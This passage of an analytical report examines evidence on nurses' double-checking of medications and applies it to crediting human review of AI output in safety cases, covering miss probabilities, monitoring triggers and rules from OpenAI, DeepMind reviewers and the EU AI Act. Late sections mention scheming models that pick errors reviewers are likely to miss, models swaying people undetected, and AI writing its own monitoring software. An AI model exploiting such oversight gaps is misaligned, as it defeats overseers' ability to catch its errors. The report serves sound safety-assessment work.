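Most of these studies allow a rough estimate of the second nurse's conditional miss probability, which is the chance of missing an error that the first nurse left. The estimate is the errors left after two nurses divided by the errors left after one. If the nurses' misses were independent, this probability would equal the rate at which one nurse misses errors, which only the planted-error trials measured.

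| Evidence | Errors left by one nurse | Errors left by two | Second nurse's miss probability | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of 1992, per 1,000 doses | 2.98 | 2.12 | 71% | Not known |
| Sydney wards, check required | 42.4% | 40.5% | 96% | Not known |
| Sydney wards, check optional | 33.7% | 26.2% | 78% | Not known |
| Simulation of 2018, wrong dose | 91% | 67% | 73% | 91% |
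| Simulation of 2018, wrong drug | 46% | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Simulation of 2026, all nurses | 33.7% | 22.3% | 66% | 34% |
| Simulation of 2026, experienced nurses | 36.8% | 17.5% | 48% | 37% |
| Simulation of 2026, less experienced nurses | 27.0% | 33.0% | Over 100% | 27% |

The best estimate comes from the 2026 trial, in which a single nurse missed 34% of the errors. If two nurses' misses had been independent, together they would have missed 34% of 34%, or about 11%. They missed 22%, so the dependence ratio is about 2. After adjustment, the trial's estimate of the improvement is smaller, an 11% increase in the errors caught. On that estimate, the second nurse would miss about 78% of the errors the first missed, with a range from 59% to 98%.

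The miss probability comes out above 100% because the calculation assumes that the first nurse checks as carefully when a colleague will check after her as she does alone. If the less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors alone, they caught only about 58% as first checkers and missed 42%. The pair missed 33%, so the second nurse missed nearly four-fifths of the errors the first had missed. Adding the second check weakened the first by about as much as it helped. Multiplying miss rates leaves out this effect because it assumes that each check works as well as it would alone.

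In the 2018 simulation, by contrast, pairs caught 33% of wrong-dose errors (7 of 21), more than the 17% expected if the two people's errors were independent. But the confidence interval runs from about 15% to 57%, so the result is compatible with independence. The two groups were also giving different drugs, which weakens the comparison.

The Sydney wards have no measured miss rate for a single check. If nurses had missed errors at the rate in the 2026 simulation, and independently of each other, the required checks would have cut the share of doses with an error from 42% to about 14%. The actual share was 40.5%. The simulated errors may have been easier to spot, and some ward errors may have been habits that both nurses considered normal practice, such as preparing a drug differently from the manufacturer's instructions. The raw comparison also depends on only 231 doses without a full check,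 some of which had a partial one. The adjusted odds would put the second nurse's miss probability between about 76% and more than 100%, so the risk reduction factor for the checks as nurses performed them is probably no more than about 1.3.

### Whether weak results count against independent checking

The Sydney study shows that a policy requiring independent checks did little good in a hospital where nurses almost never did them, but it doesn't show that independent checks fail. If the 36 independent checks had caught every error and the primed checks had caught none, the share of double-checked doses with an error would have fallen from 42.4% to 42.0%, a difference too small for a study of this size to detect. The researchers accept that their study couldn't show whether independent checks work.

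To judge its current rule, a hospital needs to know the effect of checks as nurses actually do them, which is close to zero. If it is deciding whether to make the checks independent, it needs to know what independent checks would achieve.

In the 2026 trial, even when nurses followed an independent procedure, the second nurse missed at least half of the errors the first had missed, by most ways of calculating it. Priming therefore can't be the whole explanation for the weak results on the wards. Other likely reasons are social loafing and errors that are hard for every nurse to spot. But the trial had no group that did primed checks, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from independence and how much from having a second person there.

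A trial could compare single checks, primed double-checks and independent double-checks by randomly assigning nurses to three groups and planting the same errors in each. The researchers would record the first nurse's conclusion before the second nurse started, so that they could count the second nurse's misses directly. If primed checkers missed 70% of the errors that the first nurse missed and independent checkers missed 50%, each group would need about 93 such errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means planting roughly 280 errors per group, or about 830 in total, compared with 640 in the 2026 trial. The actual number would be higher because each nurse would check many doses.

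The rule itself would be the problem if primed and independent checkers did equally badly. Even if independent checkers did much better, hospitals would still have to get nurses to check independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. Nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on busy wards.

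### Selective use or no requirement

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that campaigns against medication errors, defends double-checks if hospitals use them selectively. Its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, argues that a lack of good evidence doesn't show that the checks have no benefit. According to ECRI (2021), a patient safety organisation affiliated with ISMP, ISMP doesn't want double-checks for every high-alert medicine and accepts that inconsistent checks may bring little benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that ISMP ranks checklists and double-checks fourth among seven types of strategy for reducing errors.

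Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) reports that ISMP also advises matching the check to the error. Bedside barcode scanning may be more reliable for confirming the patient, drug and dose, while an independent check by a person may be better for catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mix-up between two lines into the same patient. The advice is sensible, since a scanner doesn't get tired or defer to a senior colleague, but the studies above don't measure how well a second nurse catches pump errors.

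Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring most double-checks and let nurses decide when to do them. Her strongest argument is the nursing time they take. In the Sydney study, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The researchers estimated that this cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year. (Her 2026 article cites the same study but gives A$4.5 million.) Even if the whole raw difference among doses that required a double-check were a real effect of checking, there would be 19 fewer doses with an error per 1,000, and each would take nearly six hours of a nurse's time. Finding a second nurse also interrupts other work and can delay urgent drugs.

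She also argues that sharing responsibility makes each nurse less careful. ISMP's article *Independent Double Checks* (ECRI) acknowledges that many practitioners see sharing responsibility for safe use as the main purpose of the check. These practitioners have a reason to value the second signature even if the check catches no errors.

The evidence on removing the checks is encouraging but limited. Westbrook cites a study by Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks of high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. But fatal overdoses are so rare that one unit could hardly detect a change in their frequency. In Britain, NIHR SafetyNet's *Single and Safe Intervention for MEDication administration (SaSI-MEDs)* (2025) describes a programme to test whether stopping double-checks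 saves money without harming more patients, and Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is the protocol for a feasibility study.

Neither ISMP nor Westbrook supports the routine primed check that nurses did for more than 90% of the required doses in Sydney. ISMP would have the hospital choose in advance which doses still need a second person, while Westbrook would leave that choice to the nurse. The Sydney result for optional checks slightly favours the nurse's judgement, but only for minor errors. That judgement also can't help with errors the nurse doesn't suspect, which for insulin or chemotherapy are the errors a hospital has most reason to fear.

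### What carries over to reviewing AI output

A reviewer who reads an AI's answer and then approves it is doing a primed check. Results from the Sydney wards show that clear instructions to check independently can fail almost completely, even when people want to be careful. Software can hide the AI's answer until reviewers have entered their own, which doesn't rely on their discipline.

An independent check requires the reviewer to do the work again, which an organisation usually buys the AI system to avoid. The organisation can limit this extra work by asking for an independent answer only on the most important step, such as the dose, and leaving the rest to a reader or a fixed rule. It should choose that step itself and record whether the reviewer did it, because nurses at one children's hospital double-checked only 30% of dose calculations.

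Social loafing also applies when two people review the same AI output. It applies less clearly to the AI, whose error rate doesn't ordinarily change because someone will check its work. The human reviewer may still make less effort after a capable system has gone first. Physicians did worse in trials that gave them wrong AI advice, though the trials don't show whether they made less effort or were persuaded by the advice.

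The miss probabilities do not carry over to human review of AI work. Two nurses on the same ward share training, habits, a chart and often the same tiredness. A person and a model share less of this, which could make their errors less dependent. But a nurse can compare the syringe with a written order, while the reviewer of an AI-written report often has nothing comparable. The simulated nurses also met more than one planted error for every two doses, a far higher rate than someone reviewing a fairly reliable AI system would see.

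## Putting a number for human review into a safety case

Miss rates from hospital wards don't carry over to AI review, so a team writing a safety case has to decide how much risk reduction to credit to its own reviewers. Suppose an AI errs on 2% of cases. Independent judges recheck 20,000 of its answers and find 400 errors, of which the reviewers missed 12, or 3%. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss probability is 4.8%. The same reviewers have a reference miss rate of 1%.

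The team's claim depends heavily on which of four policies it follows.

| Policy | Miss probability used | Cases that end in an escaped error | Escapes in 10,000 cases | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit without proof of independence | 100% | 2% | 200 | 1 |
| Fixed cap of a factor of ten | 10% | 0.2% | 20 | 10 |
| Upper limit of the measured miss probability | 4.8% | About 0.1% | 10 | 21 |
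| Full multiplication by the reference miss rate | 1% | 0.02% | 2 | 100 |

In the test, 12 errors escaped in 20,000 cases, or 6 in 10,000. The estimate from full multiplication is a third of that rate, and the estimate that gives human review no credit is 33 times that rate.

### No credit without proof of independence

Under this policy, a safety case gives human review no credit until the developer proves that the reviewers' errors are independent of the AI's. The main argument for the policy is that the developer usually measures how much review reduces risk and benefits from a high figure. A developer who gets no credit has to make the AI safer or add automatic checks, and any errors the reviewers catch add to the safety margin. A safety claim that doesn't rely on review also stays true when reviewers tire or the organisation replaces them. For harms that could kill many people, these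 advantages may outweigh the policy's drawbacks.

The 2% holds as long as the AI's error rate is right, though it leaves out correct answers that reviewers overturn.

The policy is wrong to require proof that human and AI errors are independent. The reviewers in the example miss the AI's errors three times as often as other errors, so the errors are clearly linked, yet the reviewers still stop 388 of the AI's 400 errors. The policy gives them the same credit as people who approve everything, so the developer gets no more credit for improving the review. Even if the errors were independent, proving it would take tens of thousands of cases. Asking for evidence of how well reviewers catch this AI's own errors would avoid both problems and keep the burden of proof on the developer.

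### A fixed cap

The process industry's factor of ten for an operator's response is the obvious model for a cap on the credit given to human review. Regulators can apply a cap consistently, and a developer can't exceed it by running a test that overstates how well reviewers perform. A cap also leaves a margin for conditions the test missed. In the example, the true miss probability could rise from 3% to 10% before the claim became false.

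The 0.2% holds only if reviewers miss no more than 10% of this AI's errors. In most of the studies of people checking AI output, reviewers missed far more. The programmers in the coding experiment missed 61% of silent defects. A team that assumed a factor of ten with reviewers like these would claim that errors escape in 0.2% of cases, when the true figure would be 1.2%. A cap is therefore safe only as a limit on what a team may claim from its own evidence, not as a default for teams with no evidence. The cap must also cover all the human review together, because multiplying a factor of ten for each reviewer would again assume independence.

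The drawback of a cap is that a team gets no extra credit for cutting its reviewers' miss rate from 8% to 2%, even with good evidence. If the acceptance limit were 0.15%, the team in the example would fail under the cap, although its own test supports a figure of about 0.1%.

### The upper limit of a measured miss probability

This policy needs no assumption about independence, because the 12 misses already reflect any link between the reviewers' errors and the AI's.

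Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out the same idea for expected loss:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm

They prove that the middle term equals the probability that a person or system carries out the failed output, provided that harm occurs if and only if this happens. If nothing goes ahead without a reviewer's approval, that is the conditional miss probability. They argue that organisations tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on reducing this term, and that the term still needs empirical estimates.

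Their formula also requires the failure rate to be the same at every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah point out that this may not hold, because a highly automated system may handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases. A 2% error rate measured in a small pilot could therefore underestimate the full system's error rate.

Counting the 12 escapes in 20,000 cases directly gives an upper limit of 0.097%, which agrees with 2% × 4.8%.

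The 4.8% still has the same weaknesses as any figure from such a test. It would rise to 6.0% if the judges had overlooked four escapes. It would be 7.6% if the 400 errors came from 100 causes, with four errors each, and the reviewers either caught or missed all four errors from each cause.

A team can investigate the judges and the causes before it makes a claim. Whether the future will resemble the test needs continued monitoring.

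### Full multiplication backed by an argument about mechanisms

A developer may need a miss probability lower than any practical test can show, or may need a figure before the AI has made enough errors to test reviewers on. The developer can then rely only on an argument about why the AI and the reviewer fail. Suppose the AI's errors come from misreading scanned forms, and the reviewer phones each customer to confirm the details. A smudged scan can't affect the phone call, so there is good reason to think the reviewer will catch these errors as often as any others. An argument like this can still hold after a model update, because it depends on where the information comes from, not on which model reads the form.

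The 0.02% figure holds only if the argument covers nearly all of the AI's errors. In the earlier beta-factor calculation, a shared cause behind only 1% of the AI's errors raises the conditional miss probability to 1.99%, so the number of errors that escape is about twice the number in the safety case. The team would have to rule out a shared cause for more than 99 errors in 100, and few arguments about people and language models are that complete.

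In the example, the test contradicts the argument that reviewers miss only 1% of the AI's errors. If that were their miss rate, they would miss 12 or more out of 400 less than one time in 1,000. Eight errors with a shared cause could explain the result, because the reviewers would miss those eight and about four of the other 392. A team with these data can't defend the 1%, however convincing its account of the mechanisms. It could look for errors with a shared cause, remove that cause, and test again.

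### What voids a measured credit

A measured credit for human review applies only to the model version, mix of cases, workload and group of reviewers it was measured with. A safety case that uses the 4.8% should include a list of changes that would invalidate the claim and a way for the organisation to detect them.

| Change | What to monitor | When to suspend the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Version of the model, its prompts and its tools, plus its answers to a fixed set of questions | On any change that could alter the errors |
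| Different mix of cases | Share of cases of each type, compared with the test | When a hard type exceeds the share at which the claim fails |
| Heavier workload | Answers per reviewer per shift, and the shortest review times | When reviews become faster than in the test |
| Reviewers coming to defer | Rejection rate, and misses on planted errors | When either differs from the test by more than chance would explain |

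A model update may remove only errors that people would have caught, as in the invented hospital audit. If it halves the AI's error rate in this way, the reviewers miss 6% of the remaining errors, and the 4.8% no longer holds. A vendor can also change a hosted model without announcing it, so the organisation should regularly run the same questions and compare the answers.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the rate of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 test cases were complex. The AI made 100 of its 400 errors on these, and the reviewers missed 9 of them. They missed only 3 of the 300 errors on ordinary cases. If complex cases grow from 10% of the work to 30%, the AI's error rate rises to 2.7%, the reviewers miss 5.5% of its errors, and 0.15% of cases end up with an undetected error. The 0.1% claim fails once complex cases reach about 19% of the work. The team should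 set its alarm below that share with some margin, because these estimates rest on only 12 missed errors.

If reviewers have so many answers to check that they approve one in ten without reading it, and check the rest as carefully as in the test, they miss 10% + 90% × 3%, or 12.7%, of the AI's errors. Errors then escape in 0.25% of cases, which is above even the capped claim of 0.2%. The average review time can hide this, because a few long reviews offset many two-second ones. The organisation should look at the shortest reviews and check whether the reviewer opened the source records.

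Reviewers may also defer to the AI and check less because it is usually right. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on using AI to review nuclear safety documents, warns that the quality of oversight when a system is introduced may not predict its quality two years later. Asking reviewers whether they would overrule the AI is a poor test. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not.

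The rejection rate is easy to track, and a drop can warn that reviewers are missing more errors. The reviewers in the test rejected at least 388 of 20,000 answers, or 1.9%. If they later reject only 1% while the AI still errs on 2%, they must be missing at least half of its errors. The AI may have improved instead, so judges need to recheck a sample before the team draws a conclusion. A steady rejection rate is weak evidence that reviewers are still catching errors, because the rejected answers might have been right.

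Stein also recommends blind tests with planted errors, and treats a falling detection rate as a possible early sign that reviewers rely too much on the AI. How quickly such tests reveal a problem depends on how many errors the organisation plants. Suppose it plants 50 a month that are as hard to catch as the AI's own, and investigates if reviewers miss five or more. At a true miss rate of 3%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 60 months. If the rate rises to 10%, the chance of an alarm is 57% each month and 81% within two months. If it rises only to 6%, the chance is 18% each month, and the first alarm takes five to six months on average.

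A miss rate of 6% already exceeds a claim of 4.8%, so the team could be wrong for about half a year before its monitoring raised an alarm. A team that claims 10% would probably find out within two months of reaching that rate. This is the best argument for capping the credit even when the test supports a higher one, because a credit is reliable only if the organisation can notice when it no longer holds. A team that wants the higher credit can plant more errors to detect such changes sooner.

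### How AI safety cases and rules treat human review

AI developers and regulators rely on human review, but they mostly describe it in words rather than numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, objects that DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, who could approve its actions, how quickly anyone could step in, or how they would shut the model down. Without these details, nobody could measure the oversight's miss rate.

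The reviewers also give examples of ordinary oversight failing when nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Of the two, only the CrowdStrike outage exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

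The closest figure to a miss rate in the review comes from DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Treating this as a conditional miss probability would give a risk reduction factor of about 2 to 3, though the conversion is loose because the people were making decisions, not checking for errors. Still, the tests show why a credit based on unintentional errors shouldn't be applied to a scheming model. The 400 errors in the example were unintentional, whereas a scheming model could choose the errors its reviewers were most likely to miss.

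Barrett and colleagues add that the AI's developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the safety case. They recommend stating in the case what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They also warn that AI systems may come to write the monitoring and logging software used to oversee AI. Human reviewers who depend on those logs would then share a source of error with the system they are checking.

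OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

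*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists several guidelines that give people a formal role. A member of another team writes a dissent identifying flaws in the safety argument and independently estimates the risk. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs when a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

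The dissent is a sensible defence against a reviewer who simply accepts the argument, but its author works for the same company and may share the training team's blind spots. The automatic pause is stronger because the run stops if no one acts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, where most reviewers of AI output work.

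The numbers in OpenAI's rules are time limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. A problem could therefore run for up to an hour before the pause, longer than Knight Capital's 45 minutes. The time limits don't help with an error that never sets off an alert.

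OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". The company says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. To do that, it needs some idea of how often the layers fail together.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a weak safeguard, because a systematic review cited by Stein found the bias even among people who knew the system was imperfect.

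Article 14 contains one number. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article doesn't set how many wrong matches they have to catch. In the hospital simulation with independent double-checks, the second nurse missed about two-thirds of the errors that the first had missed.

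Stein comes closest to asking for a miss rate. The paper's central question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein wants a qualified reviewer to form a view before seeing the AI's. Stein also recommends doing some reviews without AI, so that staff keep the skills to spot its mistakes.

Stein reports that in one large medical experiment, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 if the AI also explained its advice. Stein also reports studies in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6–11% of cases. A safety case can't use any of these figures as the reduction in risk from human review, because they measure changes in average accuracy or how often advice led clinicians to a wrong answer, not how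 often people missed an AI's errors.

Stein's paper, Article 14, the DeepMind review and the press accounts of OpenAI's training guidelines do not give a probability that human review will miss an error.

A developer that hasn't measured how often reviewers miss the AI's errors can still work out the highest miss rate its safety case allows, by dividing the acceptable escape probability by the AI's error rate. If the AI errs on 2% of cases and the limit is 0.1%, reviewers may miss at most 5% of its errors, and the 4.8% in the example just meets this. If the limit is 0.05%, they may miss at most 2.5%, which is below the 3% they missed in the test. If the safety case states this maximum, an outside reviewer can ask for evidence that the human reviewers meet it.
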